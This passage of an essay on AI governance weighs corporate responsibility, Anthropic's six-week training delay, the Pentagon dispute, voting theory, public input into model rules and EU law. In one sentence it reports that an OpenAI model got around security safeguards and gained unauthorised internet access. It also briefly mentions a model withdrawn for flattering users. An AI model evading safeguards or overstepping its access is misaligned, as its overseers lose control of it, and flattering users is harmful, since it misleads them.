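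Jan Kulveit, who warned of gradual disempowerment, objects that the essay treats humanity's current lack of coordination as permanent. He sees a race between people who build tools for cooperation and people who make human labour worthless. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement also partly supports Barnett and colleagues, because it describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

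### Whether faster is better

Barnett and colleagues want to hurry mainly because AI could produce medical cures and great wealth. About 60 million people die each year, so if full automation quickly led to a cure for everything that kills us, achieving it a year sooner could save that many lives. But if developers could use a year's delay to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, the delay would save 80 million lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. The case for speed therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, which has nothing to do with whether the technology is inevitable.

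Drago also quotes Barnett's earlier estimate of a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. Barnett and his co-founders expect people to live on government payments, investments and charity instead. This arrangement depends on those who control the wealth continuing to share it.

Finally, Drago rejects the idea that incentives excuse the people who follow them. A locksmith who opens a house for a burglar is responsible for doing so, even if another locksmith would have done it and his refusal would not have prevented the theft.

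### What a company owes beyond profit

If developers do have choices, someone has to decide what should guide those choices. Suppose an AI company could earn an extra $100 million by launching an agent six weeks before finishing its safety tests. The early launch would probably cause $300 million of damage to other people's computers, and the law would not make the company pay for it.

In a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, Milton Friedman gave the classic argument for leaving such problems to governments. A manager works for the shareholders. If he gives up their $100 million for the public good, he is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the money, though nobody elected him to do either. He may also be bad at it, since running a company does not make him an expert on social problems. Shareholders who want to help can do so with their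 own money.

Friedman thought managers pursuing profit had to obey the law and ethical custom, and compete without deception or fraud. Custom works well as a limit in an old trade such as butchery, where everyone knows what a decent butcher would refuse to sell. It gives much less guidance about AI agents, which few companies sold before 2025, so managers who wanted to follow Friedman would have to work out for themselves what decency requires.

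The philosopher Joseph Heath asks more of companies in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argues that we let companies pursue profit because competition, under the right conditions, turns that pursuit into efficient production. When those conditions don't hold, the justification no longer applies. Companies should therefore not profit from pollution, customers' ignorance or monopoly power, even legally, and they should not lobby against rules that would correct these failures. By this standard, the company must not launch early, because its $100 million comes from a $300 million loss to other people. But it need not give free computing to farmers in Malawi, because Heath's rules forbid profiting from market failures but do not require charity.

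Heath's principle gives AI developers a clear standard without requiring them to be exceptionally selfless, but it is harder to apply when the harm is a small chance of catastrophe. Almost every advanced model might impose such a risk on strangers, and a strict reading of the principle would forbid them all. Developers would have to judge how much risk is acceptable.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales agree that managers should serve shareholders, but argue that shareholders want more than money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they point out that Friedman's division of labour works only if shareholders can undo the company's harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. They cannot do so here, because if the company launched early and its shareholders gave away the whole $100 million, they would repair only a third of the damage.

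Hart and Zingales would let the shareholders vote. If the deciding vote belonged to someone who owned a millionth of the company, voting against the early launch would cost her $100 and spare other people $300 million, so she would need very little generosity to do it. Selling her shares in protest would probably change nothing, because someone else would buy them. Hart and Zingales warn that a takeover could undo the result of the vote. A bidder who cares only about profit can offer a higher price, and each small shareholder may accept because her decision hardly affects the outcome.

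A shareholder vote would still count shares instead of people, so it would favour the rich, as the market does. The people whose computers were damaged would have no vote unless they owned shares.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay runs from November to January, and Anthropic will extend it if not satisfied by then with its progress on security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to those two areas. For 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making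 future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes laws to slow the whole industry.

Delaying pretraining has cost Anthropic little revenue so far. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that customers can still buy all of the company's current models. Anthropic has given up more revenue by postponing some general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The larger risk is falling behind competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it.

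Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That added $190 billion to the company's value. But 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, notes that bargain hunters may have contributed, because the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Other technology shares also rose, and those of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gained 7.4 percent. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, but it suggests that they did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much.

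If so, the delay is a weak test of whether a company will put its judgement before its revenue. A delay long enough to lose customers would be a stronger test.

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project estimates it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait could matter more. If it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to delay AI that can do all AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

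Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their figure is not independent confirmation, because they also used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Nobody has been able to test that model against the events it predicts.

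These estimates measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. A hundred engineers might find a serious flaw in the next model during those six weeks, which would make the delay worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrived no later. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the engineers found such a flaw.

### Whether rivals follow

Amodei thinks that a company can improve its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He likens the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

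This is a market mechanism in which the bargaining power comes from employees instead of customers. It could work better than shoppers' concern for hens, because a company can easily ignore one shopper but may badly want one of the few researchers who can improve its models. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account. Employees can reward only what they see and care about, and they may also prefer a company that is winning.

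According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, before Anthropic's example in November, because one of its models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI may become. They agreed with Amodei about what the industry should do, which is easier than matching his delay. Constantin reports that only a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited its latest model's progress to AI's help in improving itself. It is too soon, after only a few days, to tell whether either company will copy the 14-day wait.

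Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies the underlying problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. A developer that slows down alone loses some of its lead and removes only its own share of the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions each company makes as it goes along. Verification matters because a company may be willing to slow down if it can see that its rivals are doing the same.

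### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic took a larger commercial risk in its dispute with the American military. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that in effect stops defence contractors from using Claude.

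The courts have disagreed about the label. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August 2026 that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the Pentagon's main designation, finding "ample support" for it, with one of the three judges dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

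Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling stands until the court acts. The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this on the full court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

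The government has a reasonable argument for not buying Claude. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) says the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. An officer should not have to wonder during an evacuation what the software will refuse to do. This supports choosing another supplier, but the "supply chain risk" label also limits what other companies may use. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

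The contract itself was a small sacrifice, worth about a quarter of one percent of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. But losing the contractors' business could cost far more, and the company could not be sure of winning in court. Compared with the training delay, the refusal is therefore better evidence that a developer will risk revenue for its moral judgement.

It is less clear whether the refusal changed what the military does. Anthropic can keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can look for a developer that asks for fewer limits. The label also gives rivals a strong reason not to insist on the same conditions, since they might be treated the same way. In this case the pressure against moral judgement came from one very powerful customer, and it would have existed even if Anthropic had no competitors.

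### Whose judgement it is

Americans who want their army to have autonomous weapons can vote for a president who agrees with them, but they did not elect Amodei and cannot vote out Anthropic's management. Friedman would say that a company should leave such questions to governments.

The objection is less persuasive when a company merely declines to do something. An engineer who refuses to design bombs takes nobody's vote away, and the government can hire someone else. The objection is more persuasive when a company's decision exposes other people to a risk, but then it applies at least as much to going ahead as to holding back. The public voted for neither Anthropic's six-week delay nor training the model in January.

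A company may also mistake its interests for principles, or knowingly present them as principles. Huxiu's *AI安全警示再升级* (2026) points out that Amodei was urging the industry to slow down in September while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, and that stricter rules could protect the leading companies. A company worth $1.4 trillion could easily afford a compulsory $50 million audit, but the same audit could put a start-up with $60 million in revenue out of business. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports similar accusations against the employees who signed the July statement, and the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

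A rule can benefit the company proposing it and still be right. One useful test is whether the company already follows the rule voluntarily. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. That gap may be reasonable, since a long wait puts a company at a much greater disadvantage when its rivals do not wait, but it also shows how much of his proposal he is prepared to follow alone.

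Finally, a sincere and unselfish company can still be wrong. Amodei thinks pausing AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small will take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver ought to stop.

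All three want to avoid a catastrophe, and they disagree mostly about how close it is and what China would do. If Amodei is wrong about either, good intentions will not protect anyone from the result. Lifland expects a government with the power to block dangerous training to have "many huge problems" of its own, but would still rather rely on it than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

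## Deciding by vote, deliberation and law

Voting, public deliberation and law give a say in AI to people who neither run an AI company nor spend much on its products. In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Kasy (2024) argues that society needs all three. An AI system maximises something measurable, such as clicks on a news feed, and because people's aims conflict, almost any objective makes some people better off and others worse off. Kasy wants the public to weigh those gains and losses through binding decisions about AI's objectives, data and computers. Customers have only limited influence over these. Daly (2026) observes in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that someone can choose freely among the options on a screen and have hardly any influence over who put them there.

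Any method of combining people's values, including a market, needs a rule for whose values count, a way to find out what those values are and a way to combine them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls these standing, measurement and aggregation.

| Method | Who counts | What goes in | How it is combined | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
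| Market | Anyone with money | Money | Goods go to those who pay the price | The poor count for little |
| Vote | Eligible voters | One vote each | Officials add up the votes | A mild majority overrides a minority with more at stake |
| Deliberation | Those invited | Reasons | People argue, then usually vote | The result depends on who attends and who briefs them |
| Law | Whoever the law protects, including children | Statutes, rights and past cases | Legislators write general rules and judges apply them | Rules arrive late and leave gaps |

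The designers of a method have to make these choices themselves, because even a vote on who may vote requires them to decide first who may take part in it.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a three-member school board must decide whether to put an AI tutor in every school, in one school as a trial, or in none.

- Ann is keen. She ranks every school first, then a trial, then none.
- Ben wants evidence. He ranks a trial first, then none, then every school.
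- Cara dislikes the tutor, but thinks that giving it to only some children would be worst of all. She ranks none first, then every school, then a trial.

Ann and Cara prefer every school to a trial. Ann and Ben prefer a trial to none. Ben and Cara prefer none to every school. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each member's ranking is consistent.

If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. If the board first votes between "every school" and "a trial", "every school" wins and then loses to "none". If it starts with "a trial" and "none", "a trial" wins and then loses to "every school".

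Other voting methods have problems of their own. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society while meeting three conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, society's ranking does too.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
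- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved only that no method works for every set of rankings, not that votes usually fail. If Cara preferred a trial to the every-school option, the trial would beat both alternatives, giving the board a clear winner.

Voters may also have a reason to misreport what they want. Baum cites work by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showing that, under common conditions, no voting method can avoid this. Suppose the board first votes between "a trial" and "none". Ben's favourite is the trial, but he can see that it would lose the next vote to "every school". If he votes for "none" instead, he gets "none", which he likes better than "every school".

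Markets do not get stuck in circles over private purchases, because nobody has to rank the options for society as a whole. Ann can buy the tutor for her daughter and Cara can refuse it for her son. This avoids Arrow's problem without refuting his result. It is a good reason not to put everything to a vote, but it does not help when people have to share one decision, as the board does.

The board could imitate a market by asking how much each member would pay to have an option instead of their least favourite:

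| Member | Every school | Trial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $600 | $300 | $0 |
| Ben | $0 | $200 | $100 |
| Cara | $100 | $0 | $500 |
| Total | $700 | $500 | $600 |

"Every school" wins, and there is no circle. The totals depend on how much people would pay, whereas Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone. The totals also depend on income, as the bids did in the auction between A and B. If Cara's income and bids doubled, "none" would beat "every school" by $1,100 to $800.

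A real market does less than this table. For given incomes, and under ideal conditions, it reaches one Pareto efficient outcome. Different incomes would lead to a different efficient outcome, and the market does not rank the two. Arrow's theorem is about ranking all of society's options, including different distributions of income. Markets do not produce such a ranking, so they do not refute the theorem.

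### Using AI and wanting it regulated

Sales and usage figures suggest that Americans like AI, but most also think it is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 49 percent use chatbots and 24 percent use them every day. It also found that 63 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, while only 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. Since 49 and 63 add up to 112, at least 12 percent of adults must both use chatbots and think AI is advancing too quickly.

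The true overlap is probably much larger. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12 percent want less. Among frequent AI users, 62 percent want more. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but a Fox News poll had a similar result. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 77 percent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

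Growing use does not seem to have made people more enthusiastic about AI. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34 percent in 2025 to 44 percent in 2026. In a separate survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50 percent a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The usage figures show that many people use AI. They don't show how much it is worth to them, because many use free versions. They also don't show that everyone chose to use it. Among employed adults, 38 percent use chatbots for work tasks, and some of their employers presumably expect them to.

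The figures on speed show that the worry is widespread. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports almost the same result from 2,140 adults in late September, with 64 percent saying too fast and 8 percent too slow. But these figures don't show what people would give up for a slower pace. Half of Navigator's respondents named health and science among the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, and someone who wants AI to slow down may still want a new cancer drug next year. "More regulation" is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify a rule or its trade-offs.

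People may also want regulation without caring much about it. In October 2026, 21 percent of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, three times the share in December 2025. But 61 percent named inflation and the cost of living. A politician who ignored AI might therefore lose few votes.

People can also want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. These answers partly reflect which party is in power. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence. In 2026, under a Republican, 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats did. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent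 experts and 21 percent chose AI companies.

People can consistently use AI and want limits on it, just as drivers can want speed limits. The TikTok users who would have paid for everyone to leave were in a similar position. A customer can cancel her own subscription, but she can't buy a slower pace for the whole industry. Polls can therefore reveal wishes that purchases cannot, and they reach people as citizens, in Sagoff's sense. But they record what people think when the pollster calls, and respondents may not have thought about the question before.

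### Asking the public to write the rules

Deliberation and structured public input are meant to produce more considered answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants used an online platform called Polis to propose 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The software found two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept proposals that had strong support in both.

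The result was a *public constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic trained one small model on each. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. It was a research model, but Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the project to the constitution for Claude 3, a commercial model.

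OpenAI has tried something similar. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published by OpenAI, mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI then published the results of another exercise in August 2025. About 1,000 participants living in 19 countries reviewed how models behaved on sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants agreed with the Spec about 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes but held back in two areas, citing practical difficulties.

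These exercises gave the public some influence, but in both cases the company chose the participants, wrote the questions and decided which answers to accept. OpenAI's exercise changed a document, which affects a model's behaviour only if training on the new wording works.

A *citizens' assembly* gives ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, time to hear evidence and debate it before they make recommendations. In November 2026 about 150 Europeans finished three months of deliberation on democratic resilience and made 23 recommendations, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). Technology was one of several topics. The European Commission says the proposals will inform its work, which leaves it free to ignore any of them. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for assemblies to have a regular place in international AI governance.

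The most ambitious proposal is a global assembly on the pace of AI. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, dispute the common view that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which each hunter would rather help catch a stag than chase a hare, but chases the hare if he expects the others to abandon the hunt.

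Suppose that two companies each gain 10 if both slow down and 5 if both race, and that a company gains nothing if it slows down alone. If racing while the other slows gains a company 7, each will slow down once it trusts the other to do the same. Landemore and Tang think that this trust requires inspection and a witness that all sides believe, and that an assembly independent of companies and governments could help provide it. But if racing while the other slows gains a company 12, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and trust alone won't stop it. Nobody knows which numbers are closer to the truth, and the answer may be different for companies and governments.

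### Turning limits on harm into training targets

A company that has collected people's preferences still has to combine them. The usual training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, pools everyone's choices between pairs of answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in its model, this amounts to picking a random person for each decision and doing what that person would choose. The method therefore ignores how much each decision matters to people.

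Suppose that an AI moderates a forum with three members and has to decide whether to leave insulting posts up. Two members prefer to leave a post up, by 4 units each, and the third prefers to delete it, by 6. The table compares each rule with a moderator that tosses a coin:

| Rule | Posts left up | Each of the first two | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 100% | +2 | −3 | +1 |
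| Maximise the total, but let nobody fall below −1.5 | 75% | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Copy a random member | 67% | +0.67 | −1 | +0.33 |

If the insults were aimed at the third member, she might prefer deletion by 60 units. Copying a random member would still leave 67 percent of posts up, and her loss would grow to 10. This is the familiar problem of a majority with weak preferences overriding a minority with strong ones.

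The second rule is what Wojtowicz and colleagues call *harm-bounded alignment*. They describe each person's preferences as a list of numbers, θₙ, showing how much that person values each feature of an outcome. A second list, ψ, records how much of each feature the model's decisions deliver. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives the person's gain or loss, so a designer can write the rule as:

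maximise Σ wₙ(θₙ · ψ), subject to θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n

Here wₙ is person *n*'s weight, and bₙ is the lowest result the designer will allow them. To protect a group, the designer can use the group's average preferences instead. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution is the same as giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their limit. In the forum, the third member's preferences count a third more than before. They also prove that each achievable ψ, apart from extreme cases that a model can only approach, corresponds to one setting of the model. A designer can therefore choose the effects on people and then work out what to train.

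They tested this on four sets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Maximising the total, pooling feedback and copying random individuals all left some of them worse off than a model that chose at random. Harm limits kept everyone from falling below a chosen floor, but lowered the average result, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of that drop came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences.

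These results were calculated from existing choices, without retraining a chatbot. They assume that a short list of features, 15 for the chatbot answers, captures what people care about. They also measure how well outcomes match people's preferences, which may differ from their welfare. A rule that responds to how strongly people prefer something gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the third member claimed to prefer deletion by 12 units instead of 6, a moderator maximising the total would delete every post. Giving each person one vote on each decision removes that incentive but ignores real differences in how much people care.

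Somebody must still set the limits. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not say who should, but they point out that existing methods already distribute harm in ways that nobody openly chose.

### The case against deciding together

A woman choosing a laptop has good reason to spend ten hours comparing models, because she has to live with her choice. If she spends those hours studying AI policy instead, her one vote among millions will almost certainly change nothing. Many voters therefore stay uninformed, and a market may make better use of what people know. Assemblies reduce this problem because each member of a group of 150 has real influence and time to learn. AI agents casting equal votes for their owners, as Krier suggests for some questions, could also do the studying, if they were loyal to their owners.

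Companies also have more reason to lobby than the public has to resist them. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $200 million a year and save each of 300 million people $10. The rule would save three times as much as it costs, but each company could sensibly spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend it for $10. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that Americans think AI companies have too much influence on lawmakers. This is evidence of distrust, but only weak evidence of how much influence the companies have.

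Anyone who wants a particular result can also try to change whose views count or what people are asked. Baum's examples include giving a say only to allies, asking loaded questions and drawing electoral districts to suit one side. A company seeking approval for a teenage companion chatbot could survey only its subscribers, or ask whether lonely children should be denied a friend. People can also be excluded without bad intentions, as when OpenAI required its participants to read English, which ruled out most people. Baum adds that some ways of influencing people's values are good, such as teaching ethics, so designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they cannot get it from the same public opinion that is being influenced.

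Collective decisions are also often slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. A company can withdraw a bad model in a few days, as OpenAI did with its model that flattered users.

Most of these objections apply to markets too. Buyers are often uninformed, advertisers shape what they want, and people without money have very little influence. Markets most clearly do better on speed, at least when buyers can see what is wrong. They can also serve a minority that has money, whereas a majority vote may give that minority nothing. The usual protection for minorities is a law that stops an ordinary majority from overriding certain rights.

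### What the law forbids companies to sell

Law already overrides demand in many markets. In most countries nobody may sell a kidney, an untested medicine or a vote (Satz would approve of the ban on selling votes), even when the buyer and seller both want the deal. Legislators usually ban a sale because there is demand for it and they think the harm or the wrong outweighs that demand.

The AI Act does this for some AI systems. Article 5, for example, bars companies from selling software that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A call-centre owner might pay $1 million a year to know which of his staff are bored. The staff would lose privacy, and many could not afford to quit. The ban covers every seller in the European Union, so a company that refuses to build the software does not lose business there to a less scrupulous rival.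 Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The same article bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a companion chatbot that talks a lonely fifteen-year-old out of seeing her friends. Her willingness to pay for the chatbot would not affect whether the ban applies, but a court would still have to judge whether missing a year of parties is "significant harm", and the company would argue that she enjoyed herself.

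In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the country's rules on AI patchy and confused. Many regulators deal with some of AI's harms, but no single body coordinates them, so people who are harmed may have no way to get redress. The committee also found that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A small employer could end up paying for a fault it had no means of finding. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.
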